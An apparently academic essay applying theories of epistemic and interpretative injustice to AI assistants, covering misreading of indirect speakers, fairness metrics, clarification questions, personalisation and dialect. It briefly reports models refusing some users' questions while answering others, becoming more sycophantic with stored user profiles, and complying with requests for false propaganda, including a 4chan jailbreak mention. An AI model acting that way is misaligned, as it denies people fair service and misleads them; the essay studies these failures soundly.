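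In *Epistemic Injustice in Utterance Interpretation*, Andrew Peet calls it interpretative injustice when a hearer relies on a prejudicial stereotype and so attributes to a speaker a message she never meant. This can happen even when everyone has the right concepts available, and even when the hearer believes what he thinks she said.

The table transfers the four notions to the office.

| Injustice | What happens in the office | Has the assistant misread her intention? |
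|---|---|---|
| Testimonial | She writes that the client needs the contract by noon, and the assistant doubts it because of who she is | No |
| Hermeneutical | She needs a kind of help that neither she nor the assistant has a concept for | Probably, since she can't state it |
| Discursive | She writes "check this by noon", and the assistant treats it as a suggestion because she is a woman | Yes, about how binding she meant it to be |
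| Interpretative | She writes "whenever you have time", and the assistant assumes that people from her country are never in a hurry | Yes |

The original office assistant doesn't fit any of these rows, because it took "whenever you have time" literally from everybody and made no assumptions about the user's group.

### "She seemed vulnerable"

Peet's main case adapts the trial of Tom Robinson in Harper Lee's *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Robinson, a Black man in Depression-era Alabama, is falsely accused of raping a white woman. In the novel, he explains that he helped her because he felt sorry for her. Peet imagines him saying instead that "she seemed vulnerable". He means that she needed help, but his listeners think of Black men as sexual predators, so they take him to be admitting that he saw her as an easy target.

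Peet explains this with relevance theory, which holds that hearers try the possible meanings of a word in the order they come to mind and stop at the first that seems relevant enough. A stereotype changes that order, so these listeners think of "easy target" before "in need of help". Because "easy target" fits what they expect of Robinson, they never get to what he meant.

Robinson may make things worse by trying to correct his listeners. Asked to explain, he might say that she seemed to need a man, meaning someone to do the heavy work around the house. The same stereotype distorts this answer too, and his listeners will then take any further explanation as an attempt to get out of a confession.

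Peet identifies three harms of interpretative injustice. It silences people, because they can't get across what they know or want. It makes them answer for things they never said. And it makes prejudice against them look justified, because a hearer who keeps attributing implausible claims to a speaker will naturally conclude that she is unreliable.

All three could happen with an AI system. The user doesn't get her contract checked. If a chatbot takes a chemistry question as a sign of bad intentions, the person who asked may end up explaining a plan she never had. And a developer who reads the office assistant's logs might see that some users say there is no rush and then complain about delays, and decide that they are unreasonable.

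Peet argues that prejudice can wrong a speaker even when her message is so indirect that a fair listener would probably have missed it too. He imagines a person of colour who hints at something, and a hearer who takes the words at face value because he thinks people of colour are incapable of subtlety. Peet compares this to throwing away someone's lottery ticket because of her race. She was entitled to her chance of winning, even though the ticket would probably have lost.

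Peet's empirical evidence is weaker than his cases. He relies on a study by Alison Brooks and colleagues in which potential investors preferred business pitches by men to identical pitches by women, and rated the men's as more logical and factual. Peet infers that the investors understood the same words differently, perhaps hearing "we aim to achieve" as a promise from a man and as a hope from a woman. But they may have understood both pitches the same way and trusted the women less. That would be testimonial injustice, and we can't tell from the ratings alone which of the two happened.

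The difference affects the remedy. Fricker recommends that hearers who suspect themselves of prejudice raise their estimate of the speaker's credibility. Peet points out that this can backfire if they have also misunderstood her, because they will firmly believe something she never said. If an office told its assistant to trust users completely about their deadlines, the assistant would put the contract last with even more confidence.

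### Does it take a prejudice?

Peet defines a prejudicial stereotype as a generalisation about a social group that doesn't respond properly to evidence. This definition doesn't require feelings of contempt or superiority, so a machine that lacks them could still be prejudiced and commit this injustice. The definition also covers sets of associations that a hearer has never put into words, and a language model can certainly have those.

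According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fricker thinks that an honest mistake about someone's credibility does not wrong them in this way, and that the central cases involve a morally bad attachment to the stereotype. She discusses Solomon, a boy in a remote village who believes that women are poor abstract thinkers. His mistake is innocent because nothing around him contradicts the belief. Once he studies beside very capable women at university, he can no longer hold it innocently.

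Björkholm (2025), in *Implicit Bias, Epistemic Injustice, and Pragmatic Stereotypes*, describes stereotypes that people act on without believing them. For example, two men in a lunchroom are trying to remember the title of a novel. A woman tells them twice that it is *Rules of Attraction*. They carry on as if she hadn't spoken, until one of them gives the title as if he had remembered it himself and the other congratulates him. Both men may sincerely believe that women know as much as men.

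Björkholm's explanation starts with pragmatic stereotypes, the default assumptions that let people say less. If you ask your partner to buy tomatoes, you will get red ones, because you both assume that tomatoes are red and that you would have mentioned any other colour. People make similar assumptions about social groups, for example that a doctor is a man or that a woman won't know the title of the novel. Accepting such an assumption, in Björkholm's sense, only means being disposed to speak and behave as if it were true.

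This account suits language models because it makes no claims about what goes on in the hearer's mind. A model that takes "no rush" literally relies on a default that works for most people, as did the partner who came home with red tomatoes. Whether this is unjust depends on who the default doesn't work for and what happens to them.

Ayala-López (2018), in *A structural explanation of injustice in conversations*, goes further and explains discursive injustice by the norms that govern a conversation, without assuming that any individual is biased. In one example, a non-native speaker of English makes a point after an academic talk and nobody takes it up. Later a native speaker makes the same point and a lively discussion follows. As a test, Ayala-López suggests asking whether the same thing would have happened to someone from a more privileged group. This usually remains a thought experiment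 with people, but researchers can send a chatbot the same question twice and change only what it reveals about the user. Poole-Dayan and colleagues did this and found that Claude refused to answer questions for some users that it answered for others.

In *Interpretive injustice*, Dominik (2025) argues that a misinterpretation can wrong a speaker even if it involves no prejudice and is not part of a pattern. In his example, a religious speaker in a mostly atheist society talks about grace and virtue. Her atheist listeners interpret her words without the religious ideas that give them their meaning, so even a well-meaning summary would change what she said. In Dominik's final definition, interpretive injustice occurs whenever someone interprets a speaker using another sociolinguistic group's concepts that differ in relevant ways from the speaker's. It can happen to members of dominant groups,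 and he argues that a single instance is wrong, just as a single assault is.

The office assistant's mistake clearly fits this definition, and so does almost every misunderstanding between people from different places. By Dominik's standard, a tourist in Mainz who doesn't know the local word for hunger and guesses its meaning wrongly has done the speaker an injustice. The comparison with assault doesn't help, because an assault is deliberate. The tourist is more like someone who steps on a stranger's foot in a crowd, which wrongs the stranger only if he wasn't looking where he was going.

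Peet's condition therefore seems too strict for machines, and Dominik's seems too loose for anyone. The careless walker and the university-age Solomon both could have done better and had reason to.

### An argument from dependence

The following argument says when an AI system's misreadings wrong people, and it doesn't mention prejudice.

1. People who depend on being understood have a claim to a reasonable effort at understanding them.
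2. An organisation that puts a system in the listener's place takes on the duty to make that effort.
3. The system's misreadings fall more heavily on some groups, and the organisation can foresee this and could reduce them at reasonable cost.
4. So if it leaves them in place, it wrongs the people who are misread.

Speakers depend heavily on their hearers, which supports the opening premise. Townsend, in *Discursive Injustice and the Speech of Indigenous Communities*, notes that people can't promise, warn or tell anyone anything unless others take them to be doing so. Peet quotes the philosopher Ishani Maitra, who calls speech our first line of defence against many injuries. Someone who can't make herself understood to a doctor or an emergency dispatcher may have no other way to get help.

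How hard someone must try to understand another person depends partly on their role. A passer-by who doesn't speak a tourist's language may shrug and walk on, but a dispatcher has to try to understand her callers, because they rely on her and it is her job to listen. People also have a stronger claim to be understood when more is at stake, so users of a hospital's system are owed more than users of a chatbot that recommends films.

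Speakers are entitled to an interpreter's effort to understand them, but not to a correct interpretation, which answers the objection that every interpreter makes mistakes. Kukla similarly says that nobody fully controls what their speech acts end up doing, and that this is not particular to disadvantaged speakers. In Peet's example of a harmless mistake, a well-dressed social scientist in a noisy bar says that he works on "current opinions on markets", and a listener hears "currency options markets" because the speaker looks like a banker. The listener relied on a stereotype, but anyone would have done the same in a loud room.

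Another objection is that some stereotypes are accurate. Peet accepts that accurate generalisations about a group usually help hearers work out what its members mean, and ignoring them could itself show a lack of effort. A listener who knows that people from the user's home town say "whenever you have time" about urgent matters will understand her better than one who treats everyone alike.

But a generalisation that is accurate about one population can be wrong about part of it. "People who say there is no hurry are in no hurry" is fairly accurate about the office as a whole, so the assistant relies on it and misreads a minority. Even a generalisation about the right group can mislead. The younger of the two sisters in Delhi wants help refusing an arranged marriage, and a chatbot that assumed she thinks like most people around her would serve her badly. Neither Peet's definition nor Dominik's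 covers her case if the generalisation responds to evidence and comes from her own community. The argument from dependence does, because she has told the chatbot what she wants, and a reasonable effort at understanding her includes giving her own words more weight than her neighbours' opinions.

### Who has to listen

The second premise faces the objection that a system is not a hearer. Celia's workers owed her a response because they were people who worked for her. A program has no obligations to anyone, so a user who shouts at a ticket machine has not been denied a hearing.

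However, the premise puts the duty on the organisation, and organisations have always listened through things as well as people. Townsend's main example is Uluru, the sandstone monolith in central Australia. Its Aboriginal owners, the Aṉangu, regard it as sacred and forbid visitors to climb it, and an elder told visitors in the park's guide that they should not. Yet the government agency that managed the park jointly with the Aṉangu maintained steel handrails and a large car park for climbers, along with a sign that read "Climb Open" in good weather. Tour operators told customers that climbing was a personal choice. Townsend argues that, until the climb closed in 2019, all this reduced the owners' prohibition to a polite request.

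The handrail was part of how an institution responded to what the Aṉangu had said, though a handrail isn't a hearer either. An office assistant's queue is likewise part of how the office responds to its users. If the office replaces the clerk who read these messages with a program, the user depends on the office as much as before. Installing a program that doesn't understand her no more frees the office from its duty than hiring a clerk who didn't understand her would have.

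The duty is harder to divide between the organisation and the developer of the model. A small office can't retrain a language model or test it on hundreds of ways of asking for help. The developer can, but it doesn't know that this office handles contracts with noon deadlines. It seems reasonable to hold each responsible for what it can find out and change. The developer should test how well its model understands different groups and publish the results. The office should look at those results, watch for complaints, and give people another way to reach someone when it matters.

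Both the supplier of an AI system and the organisation using it can fail to make sure it has been checked, as happened at the American 911 centre whose staff had no evaluation data for their automatic translation service. The staff could have asked for the data before relying on the service, and the supplier could have offered it. If each party assumes that the other has checked, the caller who texts in Nepali has a complaint against both.

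### What an organisation can foresee and change

Solomon's story shows why the third premise includes foresight. A developer that trained a model in good faith and had no sign of trouble is like Solomon in his village. Now that results on dialect, hedging and indirect requests have been published, developers are like Solomon at university. They may doubt that a particular result applies to their model, but they have reason to check.

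Foresight matters more when errors can be avoided, and some of these plainly can. The phone agents in *ElderBench* did much better once the researchers had reworded older people's requests, even though the agents themselves hadn't changed. Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, come close to saying that nobody can do anything about such failures when they trace them to inherent limits of current technology, in particular that models have no bodies and have never lived in a culture. If these limits caused all the errors, leaving them in place would wrong nobody, although using the system for something important still might.

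The user can often correct the system herself, with less trouble than she would have correcting a person. A chatbot is unlikely to take offence, and "sorry, I need it by noon" takes a few seconds to type. According to Björkholm, someone who challenges a stereotype among other people may annoy them, they may discount her objection because of that same stereotype, and the effect of her challenge tends to wear off. The effect of correcting a chatbot can wear off too. If the assistant doesn't carry the correction over to its next conversation, it will make the same mistake and she will have to correct it again.

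The reply fails when the user can't see the mistake. The low-income student whose chatbot left out the federal grant had no reason to complain, because she didn't know the grant existed. A user whose contract is at the bottom of the queue doesn't find out until noon. Even when correction works, the work of correcting falls to the people the system understands worst. Kay and colleagues cite a study in which African American users had difficulty controlling voice technology unless they changed how they spoke. Other users didn't have to make that change.

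The privacy objection is more serious. To understand someone better, a system often has to know more about her, and she may prefer an occasional misreading to an assistant that keeps a record of where she grew up. The claim to be understood is hers, so she can waive it. An organisation that collected such data against her wishes would wrong her in another way. So "reasonable cost" in the third premise has to include her loss of privacy as well as the organisation's spending.

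The objection doesn't justify doing nothing, though. Some improvements need no personal information. An assistant can learn that "whenever you have time" has more than one use, and ask which is meant when the difference matters. The indirect speaker also gives up more privacy under the present arrangement, because she has to explain her background to get the accurate reading that majority speakers get without telling the assistant anything about themselves.

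### Are unequal error rates unfair in themselves?

According to the third premise, errors fall more heavily on some groups. The long dispute over whether this is unfair in itself started with American courts. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely defendants are to commit another crime. It found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as white ones. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant the same for both groups, since Black and white defendants with that score reoffended at about the same rate. This property is called calibration.

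Computer scientists soon proved that when groups differ in how often the predicted thing happens, no imperfect system can be calibrated and also have equal rates of both kinds of error. Suppose, for example, that the office assistant reads everyone equally well. It rates some messages as 80% likely to be urgent and the rest as 20% likely, and these figures are correct in both departments, sales and the archive. The assistant treats the 80% messages as urgent. Sales simply has more urgent business than the archive.

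| Out of 100 messages | Sales | Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Rated 80% likely to be urgent | 75 | 25 |
| Rated 20% likely to be urgent | 25 | 75 |
| Actually urgent | 65 | 35 |
| Urgent, but the assistant lets them wait | 5 (8% of urgent ones) | 15 (43% of urgent ones) |
| Not urgent, but the assistant puts them first | 15 | 5 |

The assistant makes 20 mistakes in each department, but it misses 43% of the archive's urgent messages and only 8% of the sales department's.

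The philosopher Brian Hedden argued in 2021 that differences like this are not unfair in themselves. He imagined people assigned to two rooms, each person holding a coin labelled with its exact chance of landing heads. A predictor that reads only the labels treats everybody fairly, yet its error rates can differ between the rooms because the rooms contain different mixtures of coins. Hedden concluded that calibration within each group is the only common statistical test of fairness that could be a requirement. Robert Long argued in the same year that fairness doesn't require equal rates of false alarms.

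Eleonora Viganò and colleagues replied in 2022 that what is fair for coins may not be fair for people. A coin's label gives the chance for that very coin, whereas most systems judge a person from data about other people who resemble her. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman had defended error rates more cautiously in 2020. She argued that a difference between groups in the balance of the two kinds of error suggests unfairness without proving it, because whoever built the system may have weighed the harms of the errors in one group's favour. In the table, the assistant's errors mostly give sales too much attention and the archive too little. On Hellman's view, the office would have a reason to ask whether it had chosen the cut-off with the sales department in mind.

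Hedden seems right that unequal rates alone prove little. But the argument from dependence doesn't rest on unequal rates alone, because the systematic misreadings described so far are mostly unlike the case of the two departments. The assistant that learned from pooled messages put the chance of urgency at 17.6% for everyone who wrote "whenever you have time", when the right figure for indirect speakers was 67%. The same score corresponded to very different chances of urgency in the two groups, so the assistant fails even the test that Hedden accepts.

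Passing that test would not be enough either. Suppose the assistant understood direct speakers almost perfectly, but ignored what indirect speakers wrote and rated each of their messages as 50% likely to be urgent. If half of those messages are urgent, the assistant is calibrated for both groups. The indirect speakers can still complain that nobody tried to understand them, and neither calibration nor equal error rates captures that.

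Equalising error rates may make the assistant less accurate for other people. In the pooled example, the assistant could treat every "whenever you have time" as urgent. It would then read 75 more of the indirect speakers' messages correctly and 2,375 fewer of everybody else's, or about 32 new mistakes for each one it removed. It could also equalise the rates by misreading the majority on purpose, which would help nobody. An organisation has a duty to remove the errors it can remove at reasonable cost, but it has no duty to do either of these things. Teaching the assistant to tell the two uses of the phrase apart would help the indirect speakers without causing it to misread anyone else more often.

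Even if equality isn't the point, the complaint is stronger when avoidable errors fall on particular groups than when they fall on people at random, though they would be objectionable either way. The same people bear the errors every time, so small losses add up. And because the errors barely affect average accuracy, they are likely to last unless somebody has a duty to look for them.

The conclusion also has to cover users whom a better system would still have misread, since nobody can show that it would have understood a particular vague message. Peet's lottery ticket helps explain how the organisation has wronged even these users, because it left them with a worse chance of being understood than they were entitled to. With that addition the argument seems sound, but it doesn't apply to errors that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, errors that only an unacceptable intrusion could prevent,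 or casual uses in which little depends on being understood.

### Epistemic injustice in generative AI

Kay and colleagues apply Fricker's ideas to programs that produce text and images, and distinguish four kinds of injustice. In amplified testimonial injustice, a model repeats falsehoods from its training data that discredit people. Their evidence is a 2023 test by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, in which ChatGPT complied with 80 of 100 requests for false stories. One of these stories claimed that parents of children killed in the Parkland school shooting were paid actors. The newer GPT-4 complied with all 100 requests. Manipulative testimonial injustice is the deliberate version, as when users of the forum 4chan shared instructions for getting Microsoft's image generator to produce racist propaganda.

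The third kind, hermeneutical ignorance, occurs when a model lacks the cultural understanding to interpret people's experiences. Kay and colleagues describe pictures from the image generator Midjourney in which Native Americans and Japanese feudal warriors pose for group selfies with broad American smiles. The fourth kind, access injustice, occurs when people get worse or different information because of who they are. GPT-3.5 gave lower average death counts for an airstrike on alleged Kurdish fighters when asked in Turkish than when asked in Kurmanji, a Kurdish language.

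These are real failures, but few of them are misreadings. ChatGPT understood the requests for propaganda, and Midjourney presumably produced the cheerful selfies from the past that users asked for. The people misrepresented in those pictures were not the ones using the system. The question in Turkish was probably as clear to GPT-3.5 as the one in Kurmanji. Hermeneutical ignorance is the failure closest to the subject, and Kay and colleagues say that it can lead a model to misinterpret marginalised people even without discriminatory intent behind the tool. Their example concerns portrayal, though, so the evidence for misinterpretation has to come from other work, such as the studies of dialect. The systems they discuss are also several generations old.

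Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026), in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, try to turn such notions into numbers. They represent an injustice as the gap between an ideal condition, I\*, and the actual one, I:

Δ = |I\* − I|

For testimonial injustice, one paper measures the gap between how reliable a speaker is (I\*) and how much credibility she gets (I). It then applies economists' indices of resource inequality to see whether the gaps are spread evenly or concentrated on a few people. The paper tries this in a simulation of a recommender system that influences its users' opinions over time, and argues that such gaps can persist in a system that meets the usual standards for error rates.

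Their list of twelve kinds of epistemic injustice does not include Peet's, which would be harder to measure than most. Peet observes that credibility lies on a scale, so a hearer can correct it upwards, while a misunderstood sentence has many possible meanings and no single direction in which to correct it. The formula works only where the question has been reduced to a single number, such as the probability that a request is urgent.

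In the office example, I\* could be the probability that a well-informed listener would assign, and I the probability that the assistant assigns. For "whenever you have time", the gap between them is then about 3 percentage points for the majority and 49 for indirect speakers. Indirect speakers send only 6% of the messages with the phrase but bear half of the total gap. The economists' indices can reveal this kind of concentration, which is hidden by the average gap of 6 points across all these messages.

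Someone still has to supply the ideal figure by finding out what the users meant. The absolute value also hides the direction of the error. The assistant slightly overestimates the majority's urgency but greatly underestimates that of the indirect speakers, who are the only ones left waiting. Quaresmini and colleagues count a gap as an injustice only if it is systematic and reflects prejudice about identity, and they leave open what makes it wrong. Under the argument from dependence, the 49-point gap wrongs the indirect speakers if the office or the developer could have learned of it and narrowed it with reasonable effort.

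## Ways to reduce misreading and what they cost

A misreading wrongs someone only if the organisation could reasonably have prevented it, so the drawbacks of each remedy matter as well as the errors it removes. The most obvious remedy is to ask the user what she means.

### When a question is worth asking

Suppose the office assistant is about to put a request last. Let p be the probability that this is a mistake, L the loss to the user if it is, and c the burden on her of reading and answering a question. Going ahead costs p × L on average. Asking costs c, provided that her answer settles the matter. The assistant should therefore ask when

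p × L > c

Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, call the left-hand side expected regret and use it to explain when people ask for clarification. In one experiment, 125 participants imagined situations such as a customer asking a bartender what drinks there are. If they didn't know what kind of drink the customer wanted, they were more likely to ask when the list was long and to recite all of it when it was short. In a second experiment, participants responded to instructions such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" They were much more inclined to ask when there were two possible cabinets instead of one, but a third made no further difference. Making a mistake more serious had a smaller effect. People seem to follow the rule roughly, paying more attention to whether they are unsure than to how unsure they are.

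The rule fails when the assistant is confident and wrong. In the earlier example of the indirect speaker, each polite phrase made the assistant think her request was less likely to be urgent, when it was actually more likely. The table applies the rule to her requests, using invented values of 10 for the loss from a missed deadline and 1 for the burden of a question.

| Polite phrases in the request | Estimated chance that it is urgent | Estimated loss from waiting | Does the assistant ask? | True expected loss |
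|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 14% | 1.4 | Yes | 6.7 |
| Two | 2.7% | 0.27 | No | 8.0 |
| Three | 0.5% | 0.05 | No | 8.9 |

When the user includes one polite phrase, the assistant asks her a question. When she includes two, it estimates a 2.7% chance of error and goes ahead, although the true chance is 80% and asking a question, at a penalty of 1, would have spared her a loss of 8. The more politely she words her request, the less likely the assistant is to check. The rule weighs the losses correctly, but it takes the chance of error from the same model of human behavior that caused the misreading.

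Learning from everyone's messages only partly solves this. The pooled estimate was 17.6% for any message with the phrase, which is high enough to justify asking when the loss is 10. If the loss is 5, the pooled estimate gives an expected loss of 0.88 and the assistant doesn't ask anyone, although asking would reduce the loss for each indirect speaker by more than 3. A designer could have the assistant check a small random share of the cases in which it has high confidence. Asking one user in twenty would add an average loss of 0.05 per message, and the assistant would soon learn from the answers that some "no rush" requests were urgent.

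The wording of the question matters too. A polite user may answer "no" to "Is this urgent?" even when it is, but if asked "When does the client need it?" she can state the deadline without seeming pushy.

*Value of Information* (2026) describes an agent that subtracts a fixed penalty for each question and acts once no question is worth the penalty. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), the assistant uses a language model to list several things the user might mean and weigh how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's answer to a possible question, estimates how much better it could act afterwards, and asks only if the improvement exceeds the penalty for asking.

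On simulated household tasks, this assistant satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences. A model that other researchers had trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. An assistant that always asked did about 6 points worse than this one. In a separate test in which users could easily correct a wrong answer, the assistant often answered first, because asking would have had no benefit. Answering first makes sense for a draft email, which the user can send back, but not for the contract, because her correction would come after noon.

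These users were all simulated, and the list of possible meanings came from a language model. If "she is only being polite" is missing from that list, or gets almost no weight, the calculation will be as overconfident as the one in the table's second row.

### Whether language models ask, and who does the answering

Many models don't ask for clarification even when they could recognise that a request is unclear. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 factual questions. Of these, 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film. Most models recognised the ambiguous questions fairly well when asked whether they were ambiguous, often 60–80% of the time. But the models nearly always answered a question when it was simply put to them. Even the Claude models, which asked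 for clarification most often, did so for at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

The gap is real, but the models were probably worse at recognising ambiguity than the title implies. Most were worse at recognising clear questions than ambiguous ones, so part of their success came from labelling too many questions ambiguous. A wrong guess about a film also does the user very little harm, so answering may be right under the rule.

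A wrong guess matters more when an AI system is carrying out a task. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) ran three models through 100 sessions each of office tasks that lacked necessary information. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude did ask, their first question came on average about halfway through the work, when a wrong assumption may already have done damage. In *LHAW* (2026), a language model judged the questions that agents asked. It found unnecessary questions in 38% of the trials in which GPT-5.2 asked anything, and too little clarification in 31% of those with Gemini models. Newer models have since replaced these, and neither set of figures compares groups of users.

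Telling a model to ask more clarifying questions doesn't seem to be enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either asked about every query or asked vague questions that didn't elicit the missing information. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) attributes models' safe, generic questions to training that mostly teaches them to answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models asked for clarification less often when they had more time to reason.

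Training a model to ask works better. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a small model for questioning a simulated user to recover details missing from a request for a picture. Each request came from a detailed description of a photograph, with up to 15 details removed and the rest rewritten as an ordinary request. Training raised the share of missing details the model recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%, with the same number of questions allowed. When it couldn't ask anything, it did no better than before training, so the improvement came from its questions rather than from better guesses.

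The same researchers tested the model with 76 people, who each tried to get it to reproduce pictures they could see. The trained model's pictures were modestly closer to the originals than the untrained model's. With the trained model, people also answered fewer questions (2.81 per picture instead of 4.90) and finished sooner (in about 440 seconds instead of 534).

However, each question was about 21 words longer and each answer about 17, so people read and wrote more in total. The trained model also seems to have asked fewer yes-or-no questions, which are the easiest to answer. All the participants were native English speakers. For someone who writes slowly in English or has dyslexia, one long answer may be harder work than several short ones, and the study can't show whether they would benefit overall.

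If answering takes her more effort, c is higher, and under the rule the assistant should ask her less often and accept more misreadings. But if the assistant ignores the difference, she has to do more work than a fluent speaker for the same result. Offering her answers to choose from would reduce that work without the assistant having to ask less often and misread her more. Some questions help no one, like the requests for more text that Gemma sent more often to users who said they were Black.

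### Remembering the individual

An assistant that remembers the answer doesn't have to ask again. In the worked example, learning that two of a user's "whenever you have time" requests had been urgent was enough to make it likely that she was an indirect speaker. Remembering this helps correct the assistant's wrong model of her, whereas a single question only prevents it from misreading one request.

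Reward models can use a person's history in a similar way. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) trains a reward model that infers a user's tastes from some of her past choices and scores answers accordingly. This would help in the college case, where low-income students almost always chose the grant information and inconsistent higher-income students chose it 27% of the time. Choosing it once raises the probability that a student has a low income from 20% to 48%, and choosing it twice raises that to above 75%. But a student can choose the grant information only if the chatbot shows it to her, and the problem was that the chatbot had stopped mentioning the grant.

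Personalisation may bring small gains on average, as it did with the PRISM data, though many PRISM participants had supplied very little information. An office assistant that works with someone every day would have far more to learn from.

The main danger is flattery. A choice between two answers shows which one the user liked, which isn't always the one that did what she meant. Someone who asks whether her business plan has flaws may prefer to hear that it has none, and a system that learns this has learned to misserve her. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of conversations from 38 people and found that models tended to agree with users more when they had such context, with stored profiles having the largest effect. (Sycophancy is the usual word for telling users what they want to hear.)

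The office assistant needs to remember that this user writes "whenever you have time" about urgent work. It doesn't need to store her opinions or where she grew up to understand her deadlines. Storing where she grew up would intrude more on her privacy and make the system more likely to guess her values from her group. She can also read, correct or delete a note about how she uses a phrase.

Users can write such notes themselves, and some have done so since ChatGPT's first months. *Exploring Large Language Models Through a Neurodivergent Lens* (Carik, Ping and colleagues, 2025) studied posts from November 2022 to January 2024 in Reddit communities for autism, ADHD, social anxiety and dyslexia. Some users found the replies "overly neurotypical", meaning suited to people without these conditions. They reworked their prompts until the replies suited them, and shared the results so that others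 wouldn't have to start from nothing.

This requires nothing of the developer, and it respects privacy because users decide what to reveal. But the work again falls on the people the system serves worst, and a text-based workaround is itself a barrier for people who have difficulty reading and writing. The models have changed a great deal since those posts, and we would need newer data to know whether users still have to do as much of this work.

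### Translating dialect and learning it

Some of the Reddit users had ChatGPT translate between their own way of communicating and that of neurotypical people. Developers can use translation similarly for dialect. In *A Multi-Agent Framework for Mitigating Dialect Biases in Privacy Policy Question-Answering Systems* (Klisura, Bernaga Torres and colleagues, 2025), one language model rewrote questions about privacy policies in standard American English before a second model answered them. The first model then compared the answer with the original question and could send the answer back for revision.

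The table shows GPT-4o-mini's scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for one set of questions in standard English and the five dialects on which the models had done worst. The worked examples are sample questions with their answers.

| Method | Standard English | Average of all six | Largest gap between two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.394 | 0.335 | 0.093 |
| Question with worked examples | 0.605 | 0.565 | 0.058 |
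| Translation and checking | 0.601 | 0.587 | 0.025 |
| Translation, checking and worked examples | 0.611 | 0.598 | 0.019 |

The paper's headline improvement, from 0.394 to 0.601, is for standard English. Those questions needed no translation, so much of the gain must come from something else, probably the second model's instructions and the extra check. Worked examples alone raise the score slightly more, to 0.605. The fairest comparison is between the second and fourth rows, where the average rises by only 0.033 but the largest gap falls by two thirds. That reduction is worthwhile, but with another model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, adding the method to worked examples slightly widened the gap.

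Klisura and colleagues also tried leaving out the name and description of the dialect. The final score fell only slightly, from 0.597 to 0.589. Dialect information improved the first answer considerably but made little difference after checking and revision, though they consider it critical. If this holds up, a system could get most of the benefit without keeping a record of which dialect anyone speaks.

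Checking has drawbacks besides the extra computing. Without worked examples, the dialect model changed the first answer in 23% of cases. About 63% of these changes corrected a mistake and 24% introduced one. The test was also easier than real use, because a rule-based program had produced the dialect questions from standard English and the translator mostly had to undo that program's rules. Translation can also hide an error from users, as it did from callers to the 911 centre, unless the system shows them its version of the question. It doesn't help the office user, because "Whenever you have time" is already standard English and a faithful translation would leave it unchanged.

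Training the model on dialect removes the need for a translator. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shopper who tells an AI agent to buy medium red pants, meaning trousers if the shopper is American but underwear if British. The researchers worked with native linguists to generate parallel conversations in nine national varieties of English that differed in vocabulary, spelling and grammar. After a small model was trained on these conversations, its accuracy at identifying which variety real texts were written in rose from 38.9% to 58.3%.

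Identifying a dialect and understanding it are separate abilities, though. The best models tested often misclassified Canadian English as American, but a model can understand nearly everything a Canadian writes without detecting the difference. A model that correctly identifies a shopper's English as British can still misinterpret "pants", which usually means underwear in Britain. Oh and colleagues treat identification as a prerequisite for reliable understanding, which seems too strong. Identifying users' dialects also means inferring where they come from without asking them.

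Linguists went through a standard list of dialect grammar features and marked which ones a model should use in its replies. They ruled out up to 90% of the list for some dialects. Native speakers of six varieties then compared replies written with all the features people use to replies limited to those the linguists had approved. On average, they preferred the limited reply in about 81% of pairs and the reply with all the features in 4%.

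The speakers' comments explain why. The fuller replies contained fillers such as "like", missing articles, and pronouns such as "youse", which people say to each other but don't expect from an assistant. Americans often say "like" too, but would find it odd in a written answer about tax. A program that uses many such features together also sounds like a caricature. An assistant can understand an informal message without replying informally, and speakers of a dialect can reasonably want that.

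The restrained replies still used local spelling and vocabulary, such as the Irish "hot press" for a linen closet. This comparison didn't include plain American replies, so the study doesn't show how much local language people want. Preferences also varied. Indian speakers chose the restrained version in 53% of pairs and the fuller one in 6%, and apparently saw little difference in the rest.

### Serving people with different values

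A chatbot can understand its users' words and still not know which values to apply to a question on which they disagree. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three ways a model could serve several value systems. An "Overton" pluralistic model presents the range of reasonable answers. (The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a society treats as acceptable.) A steerably pluralistic model can answer faithfully from whichever perspective someone chooses. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a particular population would give it.

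An Overton chatbot would tell both sisters in Delhi why some people leave the choice of a husband to their parents and why others don't. It wouldn't advise either sister against her wishes, but both already know the arguments, and each wants help with a decision she has made. A steerable chatbot would help the older sister judge the man and the younger one refuse him, if each said what she wanted or the chatbot inferred it.

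A distributional chatbot, which matches its answers to those of a population, would suit neither user. If 70% of people like them would defer to their parents, 70% of its answers would advise deferring, regardless of who was asking. Matching a population isn't a way to understand one person, though it is useful to researchers simulating a survey.

Standard alignment training may make models worse at reflecting the views of a population. Sorensen and colleagues found that models' answers to survey questions resembled those of human populations less after this training than before it. Later, in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked 1,209 Americans how well eight models' answers to 60 questions represented their views. The models scored between 0.35 and 0.41 on average, where 1 would mean representing every viewpoint.

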